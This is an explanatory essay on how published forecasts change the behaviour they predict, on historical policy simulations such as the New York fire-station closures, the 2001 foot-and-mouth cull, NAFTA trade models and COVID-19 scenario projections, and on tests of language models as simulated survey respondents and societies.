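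A stable model need not be the most accurate one. Perdomo and colleagues show this with a biased coin, and the same can happen with loans. A bank's safe customers might repay 70% of the time when it forecasts a 50% chance of repayment, with each 10 points added to the forecast raising the actual rate by 2 points. Its risky customers might repay 30% of the time at the same forecast and respond to changes in the same way. The stable forecasts are then 75% and 25%, which match the actual repayment rates. If the bank forecasts 83% and 17% instead, the actual rates are 77% and 23%, so it is wrong about both groups. Yet its average squared error falls from 0.188 to 0.183, because the customers have become easier to predict. Part of the improvement comes from making risky customers default more often.

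Perdomo and colleagues also prove that stable and optimal models are close together when reactions are weak. But they mean optimal for accuracy, and city officials care more about traffic. Suppose traffic flows best when exactly half the drivers use the new road. On the road with the mild reaction, officials can achieve this by forecasting 60%, which they know to be false. This works only until drivers notice, and then they will presumably stop trusting honest forecasts too.

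### Every round is a real trial

To retrain, an organisation needs the data $D(\theta_t)$, which it can collect only by using the model $\theta_t$ on real people. In the table, each round of publishing and counting would put real drivers in traffic. That's acceptable for a forecast of tomorrow's traffic, since a mistake delays some people by half an hour and the city can try again the next day. But when a forecast is made to justify a freeway, developers buy land and families move because of it, and the city can't take it back and try a figure of 50% on the same people. Finding a stable forecast by publishing and correcting therefore requires the one-shot attempts that simulation was supposed to avoid.

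Researchers have recently begun to count these attempts. Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments*, note that a large social media platform may collect hundreds of thousands of data points a day but be able to introduce a new model only a few dozen times a year. For a model defined by $d$ numbers and an error tolerance of $\epsilon$, they give a method that needs about

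$$d\,\log(1/\epsilon)$$

deployments. The error function has to be convex (bowl-shaped), but people may react in any way at all. They also prove that, in the worst case, no method can do much better at high accuracy. With 20 numbers and a tolerance of 0.01, the formula gives about 90 deployments, ignoring constant factors. The platform could manage that in a few years, but a city that revised its forecast once a year would need most of a century. At the end, each would have a random mixture of models instead of a single one.

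Finding a single stable model can be much harder. In *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026) prove that when the ratio $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$ rises slightly above 1, the problem becomes as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium (a set of strategies that no player would want to change alone) in a general game. Computer scientists doubt that any fast method exists for doing that. The paper also proves that some cases require exponentially many rounds of retraining, whatever method one uses. These results concern models with many numbers, and a city with one road and one forecast can find its fixed point much more easily.

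It also helps if some people ignore the forecast. According to *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026), the ratio shrinks in proportion to the share of the data that doesn't react. If 40% of drivers on the second road never looked at forecasts, its ratio would fall from 1.5 to 0.9, and repeated publication would converge slowly. The forecasts would keep getting closer to the stable point without reaching it. According to the survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), practitioners set a threshold and stop once the updates are smaller than that.

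Early forecasts can also change how people respond to later ones. An earlier survey, *Performative Prediction: Past and Future* (2023), describes research on people who lose trust after inaccurate predictions. If a city wrongly forecasts an empty road and then a full one, drivers may have stopped listening by the time it works out the correct figure.

The city doesn't have to run any of these rounds in public if it already knows how people will react. Calculating the table required no drivers because the formulas were given. A city might estimate its own formula from earlier forecasts for similar roads, but drivers may respond differently once they know the city is allowing for their response. This is a version of Lucas's objection.

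If the city knows only roughly how drivers will react, it can publish a range. On the first road, a forecast of "between 40% and 60%" stays true whichever figure in that range drivers assume, because the result will be between 50% and 60%. This resembles the nondeterministic models in guaranteed-safe AI, where a guarantee must hold for every listed behaviour. On the second road, only a range of 0 to 100% is certain to stay true in this way, and it gives drivers no information.

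### Keeping the forecast secret

The city could avoid these problems by keeping the forecast within the planning office. The simulation would then only have to predict what drivers who haven't seen the forecast will do.

A forecast is hard to keep secret, because people can infer it from the plan. A city that builds a six-lane road evidently expects a lot of traffic. A leak would also favour whoever heard first, such as a developer who could buy the land next to a junction.

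Economists have a serious argument for sometimes publishing less. Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, model people who want to judge a situation correctly but also want to act as others do. More public information always makes these people better off if they have no useful information of their own, but it may not if they do, since they may give an announcement too much weight just because everyone else has heard it. Other economists have objected that this happens only when the public information is implausibly poor compared with what people already know. The argument also gives planners little excuse for secrecy, because a forecast too unreliable to publish is too unreliable to justify demolishing houses.

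Secrecy also prevents residents from giving informed consent, because they don't know what the city expects the plan to do to them. Rittel held that nobody wants to be "planned at". In the Karlsruhe lecture, he pointed to American urban renewal projects where people revolted against buildings that might have been pleasant, because somebody had imposed them from above. He wanted the people affected by a plan to help make it, partly because they tend to know most about the problem. If the city keeps its simulation secret, residents who know which streets flood can't correct its mistakes.

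Rittel also wanted every step of planning to be open to inspection. Planners make a value judgement at each step, he argued, and nobody can reconstruct those judgements from the finished plan. If the office keeps its simulation secret and the freeway fails, outsiders can't tell whether the forecast was wrong or the planners ignored it. The office could give a sealed copy of the forecast to an auditor, who would publish it some years after the road opened. Drivers couldn't react to the forecast before then, and the planners would know that someone would check their work. But the families in the freeway's path wouldn't see the forecast until after they had moved.

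## How well have policy simulations matched what happened?

If a city publishes the traffic forecast it made before a road opened, anyone can compare it with the actual traffic. Few people have made such comparisons for simulations that governments relied on. In the best-known cases, researchers can often tell whether a forecast was accurate. It is harder to tell whether the decision was right, because that depends on what would have happened without it.

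Many early urban models were never fairly tested. American planners spent much of the 1960s building computer models of how whole cities would grow. The planning scholar Douglass Lee attacked these models in *Requiem for Large-Scale Models* (1973), published the same year as the journal version of Rittel and Webber's paper. He listed seven "sins": the models were meant to explain too much at once, gave results too coarse to use, needed enormous amounts of data, behaved in ways their builders hadn't intended, were too complicated, were prone to errors from the way computers calculate, and were very expensive. He advised planners to start with a particular problem and build the simplest model that would help with it.

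### Fire stations in New York

In 1968 the New York City-RAND Institute started a joint project with the city's fire department, which was facing a steep rise in alarms. Carter and Ignall's *A Simulation Model of Fire Department Operations* (1970) describes a program for comparing ways of placing fire companies, moving them to fill gaps and sending them to alarms. Deaths in fires are too rare to compare easily in a simulation, so the modellers also used internal measures, such as how soon a company arrives, as proxies for the department's overall performance.

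A simpler model estimated response times from the area of a region and the number of companies available there. If $n$ available companies share an area $A$, each covers $A/n$ on average. Distances within such a patch grow with the square root of its area, so the average distance to a fire is roughly

$$D = k\sqrt{A/n},$$

where $k$ depends on the street layout. Suppose a district has nine companies and three are usually out at fires. Closing one leaves five available instead of six, and the average distance rises by about 10%. If fires become so common that six companies are usually out, the same closure leaves two available instead of three, and the distance rises by 22%.

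In November 1972 the city disbanded six of its 375 fire companies and permanently moved seven others, according to *Improving the Deployment of New York City Fire Companies*, a paper from the project. It also changed how many companies it sent to alarms in the busiest areas. According to a critical account on the website of the fire officers' union, the UFOA, the modellers looked for places to cut by identifying areas with short response times where they estimated the department could close a company and still respond as quickly as in other areas with similar hazards.

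Over the following years, fires destroyed large parts of the South Bronx. The epidemiologists Wallace and Wallace (2017), in *Benign Neglect and Planned Shrinkage*, largely blame cuts based on the institute's recommendations. One objection to the method is that an area may have short response times because it has many fire stations, and many fire stations because it has many fires. The formula also treats the number of fires as fixed. But if a late crew lets a fire spread to the next building, a closure creates more work for the remaining companies, and the next closure does more damage.

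Segregation by Design's *The Bronx*, a web page about the fires, criticizes the analysis for ignoring the river between Harlem and the South Bronx. The square-root formula does ignore rivers. But RAND's *A Parametric Model for the Allocation of Fire Companies* says that its allocation model gives only a general picture and cannot evaluate specific locations, and the institute had a separate model for individual sites. The river therefore matters only if officials used the allocation model to decide which firehouses to close. Segregation by Design also says that officials used the findings selectively to justify closures, which would make them partly to blame.

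The modellers rejected the criticism. Kolesar (2012), in *Some Lessons on Operations Management Model Implementation*, calls the project a high-impact success and cites a 1980 reply to critics that he wrote with three colleagues. The first round of cuts closed fewer than 2% of the city's companies, and fires had been increasing for years before it. More closures followed during the city's fiscal crisis, while landlords were abandoning buildings. How much of the destruction the closures caused is still disputed, because nobody can rerun the 1970s with the firehouses open. The allocation model was cheap, simple and built for one problem, as Lee recommended, but it may still have been seriously wrong.

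### The foot-and-mouth cull

In February 2001, British scientists confirmed an outbreak of foot-and-mouth disease, a highly contagious infection of cattle, sheep and pigs. The government banned the movement of livestock and slaughtered infected herds. It also consulted mathematical modellers, and the University of Warwick's *Impact* page describes this as probably the first use of real-time modelling to aid policy.

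The models worked farm by farm. In one of them, the rate at which an infected farm $i$ infects another farm $j$ is, in simplified form,

$$\text{rate}_{ij} = T_i \, S_j \, K(d_{ij}).$$

Here $T_i$ is how infectious farm $i$ is and $S_j$ is how susceptible farm $j$ is. Both depend on the numbers of sheep and cattle. $K$ falls as the distance $d_{ij}$ between the farms increases, so neighbouring farms are the most likely to catch the disease, and some may be carrying it before any animal looks ill. Models of this kind supported the "contiguous cull", which required officials to kill the animals on an infected farm within 24 hours and those on every adjoining farm within 48 hours.

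The modellers thought the cull was urgently needed. On March 21, Roy Anderson of Imperial College London said on television that infection would not peak for many weeks. Donaldson (2016), in *Lessons to be learned from foot-and-mouth outbreaks*, replies that later analysis put the national peak of infection no later than that day. The cull began about a week afterwards. Donaldson was one of two foot-and-mouth specialists from the Pirbright laboratory on the government's science group, where four teams of modellers dominated the discussion. Both specialists opposed the policy. He says that the Imperial model ignored differences between species and assumed that a whole herd caught the virus at once and shed it at the maximum rate until it was culled.

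By the end, officials had killed about four million animals to contain the disease, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Modeling disease spread* (2009). They killed another two million that farmers could not move to pasture or could no longer sell. Mansley, Donaldson and colleagues argue in *Destructive tension* (2011) that the movement ban and the slaughter of infected herds had controlled the spread a week before the contiguous cull. Kitching, Thrusfield and Taylor blame "unvalidated predictive models" for the policy in *Use and abuse of mathematical models* (2006).

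If the critics have dated the peak correctly, Anderson's forecast was wrong. The cull could still have been worthwhile, because the epidemic continued for months after its peak, until the end of September. *The role of pre-emptive culling in the control of foot-and-mouth disease* (Tildesley, Bessell and colleagues, 2009) estimated what would have happened without the contiguous cull. In its simulations, an average of 13,145 farms lost their livestock to the disease or the remaining culls, compared with 10,598 in reality, and the epidemic lasted an average of 346 days, compared with 220.

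This support is weaker than it looks, because the real total was well within the range of simulated totals without the cull, which were mostly between 9,499 and 16,188. The estimate also comes from an updated version of one of the 2001 models, so people who distrust those models have little reason to accept it. Tildesley and colleagues agree with the critics that officials often culled the wrong farms, and they estimate that this poor targeting led to the loss of 1,000 to 2,000 extra farms.

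An earlier paper, *Accuracy of models for the 2001 foot-and-mouth epidemic* (Tildesley, Deardon and colleagues, 2008), tested the same type of model against the records of individual farms. In that test, the model correctly predicted whether a farm would report infection, be culled or escape in 92% of cases. But a forecast that every farm would escape would have been right more than 94% of the time, because about 178,000 of the country's 188,000 livestock farms escaped. The model identified between 5% and 15% of the farms that reported infection.

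Much of this inaccuracy was due to chance, since two runs of the model matched each other on infected farms no better than the model matched reality. Chance does not fully explain the errors about culled farms, because the model identified 20% to 30% of them, fewer than two of its runs had in common. The spread of the virus between farms was apparently easier to model than officials' decisions about culling.

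### Trade after NAFTA

The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA), which took effect in 1994, removed most tariffs between Canada, Mexico and the United States. During the debate over the agreement, economists predicted its effects using "general equilibrium" models, which calculate how prices, production and trade in every industry adjust to one another after a tariff changes. In *An Evaluation of the Performance of Applied General Equilibrium Models of the Impact of NAFTA* (2005), Timothy Kehoe compared the predictions of three of the most prominent models with what happened.

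All three models drastically underestimated the growth in trade. One predicted that Mexico's exports would grow by about half as a share of its economy, but that share more than tripled in about a decade. The models were also poor at predicting which industries would gain most.

Kehoe traced part of the failure to the way such models treat goods that countries hardly trade. In simplified form, they predict trade in product $i$ after a tariff cut as

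$$x_i' = x_i\,(1 + \eta\, c_i),$$

where $x_i$ is the trade before, $c_i$ the size of the cut and $\eta$ how strongly buyers respond. If $\eta$ is 5 and the cut is 10 percentage points, trade worth $100 million grows to $150 million. But a product with no trade before will have none afterwards, whatever the values of $\eta$ and $c_i$. Much of the actual growth came from products with little or no previous trade. This was a structural error, so better estimates of $\eta$ could not have fixed it.

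Part of the error may have come from changes other than NAFTA. The peso collapsed at the end of 1994, which made Mexican goods cheaper abroad, and a modeller asked only about tariffs could hardly have included that. Kehoe and two colleagues had earlier checked a similar model of Spain, which joined the European Community in 1986. The model did well once they added that year's fall in oil prices and poor harvest. This was a fair test of its equations, but a government deciding in 1985 would not have known about the oil prices or the harvest.

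### Scoring the COVID-19 projections

American epidemiologists faced the same difficulty in 2020. Nobody knew how many people would get vaccinated or which variants would appear, and a projection of COVID-19 six months ahead depended on both. The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub therefore asked several teams to project what would happen under stated assumptions. Most rounds had four scenarios, which combined two values of one uncertain factor with two of another, such as high or low vaccination with a more or less contagious variant.

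Suppose a model projects 10,000 hospital admissions if 70% of people get vaccinated, but only 60% do and there are 14,000 admissions. If the model projects 13,000 when rerun with 60%, then 3,000 of the error came from the assumption and 1,000 from the model. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin et al., 2023) suggests such reruns for the future but uses a simpler method itself. It discards all weeks after a variant not included in the scenarios became dominant. For the remaining weeks, it scores the scenarios whose assumptions came closest to the truth.

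The assumptions did fairly well at first. Of the 19 uncertain factors that Howerton and colleagues could check, 14 fell between the two values used in the scenarios. But new variants invalidated the assumptions in seven of the 14 published rounds, after 22 weeks on average. The hub took about five weeks to produce each round, so some of that time had passed before the results were available. It left one other round unpublished because the Omicron variant arrived first.

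Even when the assumptions held, the models' ranges were too narrow. The hub combined the teams' probabilities into a joint projection whose range should have contained the true figure 95% of the time but did so only about 79% of the time. A typical single model's range contained it only about 40% of the time. The joint projection was much more accurate than assuming that cases, hospital admissions and deaths would stay at their current levels, but it identified only 24% of the periods in which these figures rose.

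The hub's worst results came in the summer of 2021. Its scenarios were about right on how contagious the Delta variant was, but the models still missed the timing and size of the wave. Howerton and colleagues suspect that vaccine protection faded faster than expected and that people became less careful after a quiet early summer. The hub did very well on the first Omicron wave, when the modellers had early data from South Africa and people's behaviour was fairly stable. For that wave, its projections of cases and hospital admissions up to three months ahead were more accurate than other modellers' four-week forecasts.

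Separating assumptions from models also showed that, in 18 of 42 comparisons, the scenarios and weeks closest to reality did not get the best scores. This suggests that the projections were sometimes accurate despite wrong assumptions. An ordinary comparison of forecasts with outcomes would have counted these as successes.

The hub's projections helped the government decide in 2022 to recommend a new booster for a wide range of ages. The useful figure for that decision was the difference between the projections with and without a broad booster campaign. Howerton and colleagues did not try to score this difference. They could count the admissions that followed the decision, but not those that would have followed the opposite one. Planners need this difference to choose a policy, but even a careful evaluation of the forecasts cannot check it directly.

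### Matching doctors to hospitals

Simulation worked much better in the market for newly qualified American doctors. Applicants and hospital training programmes rank each other, and a computer uses the rankings to assign about 20,000 jobs. In the 1990s, critics complained that the algorithm favoured the hospitals. The organisers asked the economist Alvin Roth to design a new one, which he and Elliott Peranson described in *The Redesign of the Matching Market for American Physicians* (1999).

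In the new algorithm, each applicant first applies to their favourite programme. Every programme provisionally keeps the applicants it likes best, up to its number of places, and rejects the others, who apply to their next choice. This continues until nobody has anywhere left to apply. The result is stable, which means that no applicant and programme would both rather have each other than what they got. (Couples who want jobs near each other complicate the procedure, and for them theory can't guarantee that a stable result exists.)

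The result can depend on which side makes the offers. Suppose Ann prefers City Hospital and Bob prefers County, while City prefers Bob and County prefers Ann. Both possible results are stable, but the applicants get their first choices if they apply, and the hospitals get theirs if they make the offers.

Roth and Peranson ran the real rankings from several past years through the old and new algorithms to find out how often this happened. Only about one applicant in 1,000 got a different job. They also found that very few people could have gained by submitting a false ranking, so the new rules gave applicants little reason to change their behaviour. The organisers first used the new algorithm in 1998 and have kept it.

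Roth and Peranson had an advantage over modellers of freeways and epidemics because the rules of the match are a computer program. Their simulation ran the same procedure that would later assign the jobs, using people's actual preferences. They could also compare two policies on the same applicants, which is impossible for a booster campaign. But the simulation did not cover everything people cared about. In 2002, a group of young doctors sued the organisers, claiming that the match held down their pay.

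### Societies with known rules

In most policy disputes, nobody knows the true rules of the society, so nobody can tell whether a bad policy came from misunderstanding them. DARPA, the American military's research agency, tried to get around this by building artificial societies in a programme called Ground Truth, which it announced in *Putting Social Science Modeling Through Its Paces* (2017). Four teams built simulated worlds featuring city life, elections and group competition, a hurricane, and a civil conflict. Two research teams who did not know the rules then studied each world by requesting surveys, experiments and other data.

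The researchers had to work out what caused what, predict events, and recommend actions that would achieve a goal, such as more friendships or fewer casualties. The testers could grade all three tasks because they had the true list of causes and could carry out the recommendations in the simulated world. The table gives the results for the city from *What can simulation test beds teach us about social science?* (Naugle, Krofcheck and colleagues, 2022). The worlds changed between phases.

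| Team and phase | Causal links found | Predictions within the accepted range | Recommendations within the accepted range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chicago, phase 1 | 4% | 17% | 25% |
| Chicago, phase 2 | 12% | 35% | 100% |
| Chicago, phase 3 | 17% | 32% | 100% |
| Johns Hopkins, phase 1 | 4% | 33% | 25% |
| Johns Hopkins, phase 2 | 11% | 4% | 100% |
| Johns Hopkins, phase 3 | 15% | 28% | 100% |

In the second phase, the Johns Hopkins team found about a tenth of the causal links and got almost every prediction wrong, but all its recommendations succeeded. Choosing a good policy was evidently a different task from understanding the society, and sometimes easier. A planner choosing between two bus routes, for example, can pick the one that will carry more people even if both forecasts are far off, as long as they rank the routes correctly. The pattern was less clear in the other worlds. In the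 one with elections, the accuracy of the Chicago team's predictions rose from 14% to 50% between the first and last phases, while the success rate of its recommendations fell from 67% to 33%.

*Does big data serve policy?* (Graziul, Belikov and colleagues, 2022) describes how the Chicago team solved one of the city problems. The team had to pick the 200 residents who would make the most friends if the testers removed everyone else for a month. A random group averaged 5.05 friends each. In the first three of its four practice runs, the team chose groups using theories about age, education, income and distance, and these averaged about six. For the fourth, it picked people who lived in clusters around the homes of popular residents, and the average rose to 15.04. The team submitted a similar group, which scored 14.10, nearly three times the random figure.

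The team succeeded through trial and error in the same world where it would be graded, starting over each time. Rittel said planners lack this opportunity. A planner with an imperfect model can also practice, but the model differs from the world where the policy will take effect. The experiment therefore shows that people can choose well without much understanding when their practice is realistic, but it doesn't show how well they would choose without realistic practice.

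The researchers' ordinary knowledge of people sometimes misled them. A variable called "has Child" suggested families, but it only meant that a resident had higher expenses. Eating seemed too obvious to investigate, so the Chicago team never discovered that the city had a separate process for it, which was crucial to how disease spread. Naugle and colleagues found no evidence that more data led to better results overall, although two teams and four worlds are too few to settle the question.

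### Complexity and novelty

In 2021, Gary Polhill, who builds agent-based models (simulations of many interacting individuals), and several colleagues disputed some modellers' view that prediction fails in societies because they are so complex. They gave the example of a row of cells that are each either on or off. At every step, a cell's next state depends on its own state and those of its two neighbours. Three cells can form $2^3 = 8$ patterns, and a rule assigns a next state to each pattern, so there are only $2^8 = 256$ possible rules. Some of these rules produce very complex behaviour, but someone who had lost the rule could still predict the cells by testing all 256 against a long enough record and running forward the one that fits.

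A society has vastly more possible rules, and searching through them may be hopeless in practice. But Polhill and his colleagues argued that complexity alone does not make prediction impossible in principle. They thought wickedness was a greater obstacle, because in a wicked system new kinds of things appear and the rules change because of what the system itself does. A model may then fit the whole record perfectly and still be out of date by the next step.

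Two of the cases fit this description well. New variants of the virus spoiled half of the COVID-19 hub's published rounds, and the NAFTA models missed trade in products that had hardly crossed the border before. After Omicron, the hub partly remedied this by including hypothetical variants in its scenarios, eventually describing them only by how well they could evade immunity. No later variant overturned these scenarios. In the last three rounds, the models correctly projected further waves and their rough size, but were less accurate about their timing. The hub could allow for new variants because it had already seen several and knew how another might differ. The first new variant would have been much harder to allow for.

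Polhill and Edmonds (2023), in *Cognition and hypocognition*, agree with Rittel that trying a policy to see what happens is not a solution in such systems. For example, if Balinese farmers tried chemical fertilisers and regretted it, stopping would not by itself restore the rivers. They recommend combining simulation with discussion because each may correct the other's weaknesses. The foot-and-mouth case gives this recommendation some support. The government's science group included veterinary specialists who objected to the models' assumptions about how animals become infectious, but by Donaldson's account they were spectators for long stretches of the meetings.

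### An incomplete record

We can't infer from these cases how often policy simulations succeed. The fire-station and foot-and-mouth models are famous because people blamed them for disasters. People are unlikely to write a book about a similar model that helped a city place its fire stations well. Successes include the predictions for girls in Mexico's school programme and the fairly accurate traffic forecasts for Stockholm's congestion charge.

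Most of the people who assessed these simulations were also involved in the events. Kolesar worked on the fire project, someone who had built one of the foot-and-mouth models in 2001 co-wrote both defences of them, and members of the COVID-19 hub evaluated the hub. Among the critics, Donaldson sat on the committee whose advice he criticises. They may all be right, and they know the details better than outsiders would, but assessments mainly by outsiders would be easier to trust.

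Even if independent auditors checked every project that went ahead, the evidence would still be incomplete. When a simulation predicts that a plan will fail, planners usually drop it, and nobody finds out whether the prediction was correct. The plans they carry out are mostly those that looked good in the model, sometimes because the model overestimated them. This selection effect, known as the optimizer's curse, means that a record of finished projects will make the forecasts look worse than they were on average across all plans.

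## Can language models stand in for the public?

Most policy simulations reduce people to a few numbers, such as the share who will get vaccinated. A language model, the type of AI behind chatbots, can instead produce what a particular person might say about a plan. A city could ask ten thousand simulated residents about a road charge in an afternoon, before any real driver pays it. In tests so far, language models have been good at ranking messages by how much they change people's answers, worse at estimating the size of the change, and often poor at predicting what people do.

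### Building a simulated public

The simplest method is to describe a person to the model, for example a 43-year-old nurse who has two children and drives to work, and have it answer a survey question as that person. Repeating this with profiles that match the make-up of the population produces a "silicon sample". A more detailed version, the digital twin, is based on one real person's answers in an interview or a long questionnaire.

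To simulate a society, researchers also give each simulated person a memory and let them react to one another. *Generative Agents* (Park, O'Brien and colleagues, 2023) placed 25 simulated people in a small town for two simulated days, during which the share of pairs who knew each other rose from 17% to 74%. The language-model taxpayers who voted each other into office formed one such society. Later projects have run up to a million simulated users on imitations of Reddit and X, according to *Persona-prompted LLM agents achieve modest but genuine prediction*.

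### Answers to questions

Companies mostly want averages, such as how much customers like a product. Across 57 consumer surveys, one method using GPT-4o reached about 90% of the attainable correlation with real answers, according to *When Can You Trust Your Synthetic Users?* (2026).

*Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) reports less accurate averages. Peng and colleagues built digital twins of Americans who had already answered over 500 questions, then put new questions to 1,784 of these people and to their twins. The 19 studies covered 164 outcomes, such as whether someone would share a particular article. The twins' average answer was off by 0.35 standard deviations, which Peng and colleagues calculate is about as accurate as asking ten real people. Simulating more people would not reduce this error, because it comes from the model and not from chance in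 who was asked.

A planner may also want to know how particular people would answer. For *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interviewer talk to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. They then compared each person's answers to the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, with those of a simulation of that person. Participants retook the survey two weeks later, which showed how consistent their own answers were. The figures below come from a revised version of the study that used Claude Opus 5.5, a 2026 model. The two columns use different measures. Park and colleagues counted exact matches, while Peng and colleagues gave partial credit for near misses, so a twin that answered 6 when the person answered 5 on a seven-point scale scored 83%.

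| Source of the answers | Park and colleagues: exact matches | Peng and colleagues: closeness |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 62.9% |
| Everyone gets the sample's most common answer | 59.3% | – |
| Model with no personal information | – | 73.4% |
| Model with demographic details | 60.4% | 74.6% |
| Model with a long questionnaire (and an interview, for Park and colleagues) | 72.8% | 74.8% |
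| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | – |

In Park and colleagues' study, the interviews and questionnaires closed about two-thirds of the gap between the accuracy of the demographic simulation and the consistency of people's own answers. In Peng and colleagues' study, 500 answers added almost no accuracy beyond what age, income, party and similar details provided. The twins did somewhat better at predicting who would score higher than whom, but the correlation still averaged only 0.20.

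This is probably partly because the General Social Survey asks about politics, religion and family, which people tend to mention when they tell their life story, while Peng and colleagues chose questions that were new to the participants and to the model. Park and colleagues also used a more recent model. Questions about a new road charge seem closer to the unfamiliar ones that Peng and colleagues used.

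The first version of Park and colleagues' study became known for finding that its simulations matched people's survey answers 85% as accurately as people matched their own answers when asked again. This is less impressive than it sounds, because giving everyone the most common answer would score about 75% by the same calculation.

Even if every total is right, the simulated people may be unlike anyone real. A city might learn correctly that half its residents want less traffic and half oppose a congestion charge, without learning whether these are the same residents. Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, compared real and simulated respondents' complete sets of answers on two American surveys. With all six models they tested, some real respondents had no close simulated counterpart. Under the main settings, the models did worse than a crude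 method that invents respondents by drawing each answer at random from the real totals.

### The effect of a change

Planners usually care less about what people think now than about how a policy or a message would change it. Suppose that average support for the charge is $m_0$ without a leaflet and $m_1$ with it, and that the simulated averages are off by $b_0$ and $b_1$. The simulated effect of the leaflet is then

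$$(m_1+b_1)-(m_0+b_0)=(m_1-m_0)+(b_1-b_0).$$

If a simulation misjudges support by the same amount and in the same direction with and without the leaflet, the errors cancel. Suppose the leaflet really raises support from 50 to 53 points. A simulation that gives 60 and 63 is ten points out both times but gets the effect exactly right. One that gives 48 and 55 is only two points out each time but puts the effect at seven points instead of three.

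Early results were encouraging. *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to simulate 70 American survey experiments, and the predicted effects correlated at 0.85 with the real ones. The final version, *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments* (Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), covers 469 effects and 119,330 participants. GPT-4 was about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Its correlations were lower in 15 "megastudies" with 606 effects, but comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts.

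But the simulated effects were too large, by a factor of about two according to Bickley, an economist who reviewed the results. The exaggeration was greater in the five experiments that Park and colleagues repeated with their participants. Their best simulations exaggerated effects by a median factor of 4.9, and those built from demographics alone by 8.2. The correlation with the real effects was still above 0.9 for most versions. A city could therefore use a simulation to choose between two leaflets but still badly misjudge whether either is worth printing.

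Combinations of measures are harder to predict. *The AI interviewer* describes a test on 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 reproduced 76% of the main effects but only 47% of the interactions, where the effect of one thing depends on another. A city would need to predict an interaction to know whether the charge would work better alongside cheaper buses.

Modellers who have no experiment to compare with often check whether the simulated answers look like real ones. Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*, tested this check on an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries had seen one of 11 messages about climate change or none. The three language models matched individual answers almost as well as ordinary regression did, but their errors about the effects of the messages were twice as large. The estimated effects were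 hardly more likely to be accurate in countries where the simulated answers were most realistic. Li and Ji then gave the models examples of answers from similar people, which made the simulated answers more realistic but the estimated effects worse in eight of nine comparisons. All three models were small and fairly old, so newer ones may do better, but by the equation above, realism alone can't guarantee accurate effects.

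The best results of 2026 came from a study without any simulated people. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave language models the published plans of economics experiments, mostly randomised trials, and had them forecast the results directly. She used only papers that came out after each model's training data ended. For GPT-6 Astra, this left 862 forecasts for 21 papers. Its median error was 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for a forecaster who always predicted the average effect in the other papers. Its average squared error was a little over half that of a forecaster who always predicted no effect.

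The models' estimates of their own uncertainty were also fairly accurate. For five of the six models, ranges meant to contain the result 80% of the time did so between 75% and 83% of the time, and errors were larger when the ranges were wider. Vivalt points out that well-documented trials may be the easiest to forecast. Still, a planner who only wants to know the effect of a policy might do better to ask a model for a forecast than to simulate ten thousand residents and add up their answers.

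### What people do

Detailed information about people helped Park and colleagues predict their survey answers and personality, but not how they behaved with money at stake. Participants played five economic games, such as deciding how much of a sum to share with a stranger. None of the simulations predicted their choices more accurately than assuming that everyone would make the average choice. The simulated players came too close to maximising their own earnings, and basing the simulations on two-hour interviews did not correct this.

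Li and Ji found their largest errors in the same area. Among real participants, belief in climate change correlated at only 0.11 with taking environmental action. In one model's data the correlation was 0.39, and it rose to 0.75 when the model was instructed to reason from people's values. The model seems to have inferred people's actions partly from their beliefs, although the two are much more weakly linked in real life.

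*Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (Chen, 2026) compares simulated people with customers who were spending their own money. The data were 2,790 conversations between an AI sales agent and customers of a Chinese matchmaking service, 793 of whom paid. Chen gave a language model the customer's profile and the real conversation up to some point, and had it write the customer's next message. A second model then rated the real and simulated messages from 0 (resisting) to 4 (deciding to buy).

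The simulated messages were almost as keen as the real ones for customers who went on to pay, with a difference of 0.09, but 0.40 keener for those who didn't. Real non-buyers resisted in 25% of their messages and weighed up the purchase in 22%, while simulated ones resisted in 14% and weighed it up in 40%. The simulated non-buyers kept asking about the price when real ones said they were busy and stopped replying. Telling the model that customers may lose interest made the simulated messages less keen overall, but did not solve the problem, because part of the drop came from making the wrong customers reluctant.

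Chen suspects that training a model to be helpful and engaged makes it bad at imitating people who are neither. This could also distort a simulated public consultation. Simulated opponents of a road charge might discuss exemptions at length, while real opponents throw the leaflet away and later vote against the council.

### Trials on an artificial society

Many of the unforeseen effects that worried Rittel come from people influencing one another. A simulated society might show these effects, which a survey of separate individuals can't, but it is harder to check. Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?*, reviewed 35 studies that used such societies. In 14 of them, a main check was whether the simulation reproduced well-known social patterns. In 12, people or other language models judged whether the behaviour seemed human. Larooij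 and Törnberg concluded that even the most rigorous checks did not adequately show that a simulation was accurate enough for its purpose.

Reproducing familiar patterns is weak evidence that a simulation is accurate. Different mechanisms can produce the same pattern, so a simulation may reproduce it through the wrong mechanism and then respond wrongly to a new policy. Language models are also trained on a great deal of text about how people behave online, so the pattern may come from that text rather than from the simulated interactions.

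In *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025), Larooij and Törnberg built an artificial society to test six changes to social media. Their platform had 500 simulated users with profiles from an American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, a randomly chosen user could post about the news, repost something or follow somebody. Users saw five posts from accounts they followed and five popular posts from other accounts.

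They measured political separation with the index

$$\frac{E-I}{E+I},$$

where $E$ is the number of follows between political groups and $I$ the number within them. It averaged −0.84, which means that about 92% of follows stayed within a group. A tenth of the users had at least three-quarters of all followers, and strong partisans were slightly more popular than moderates.

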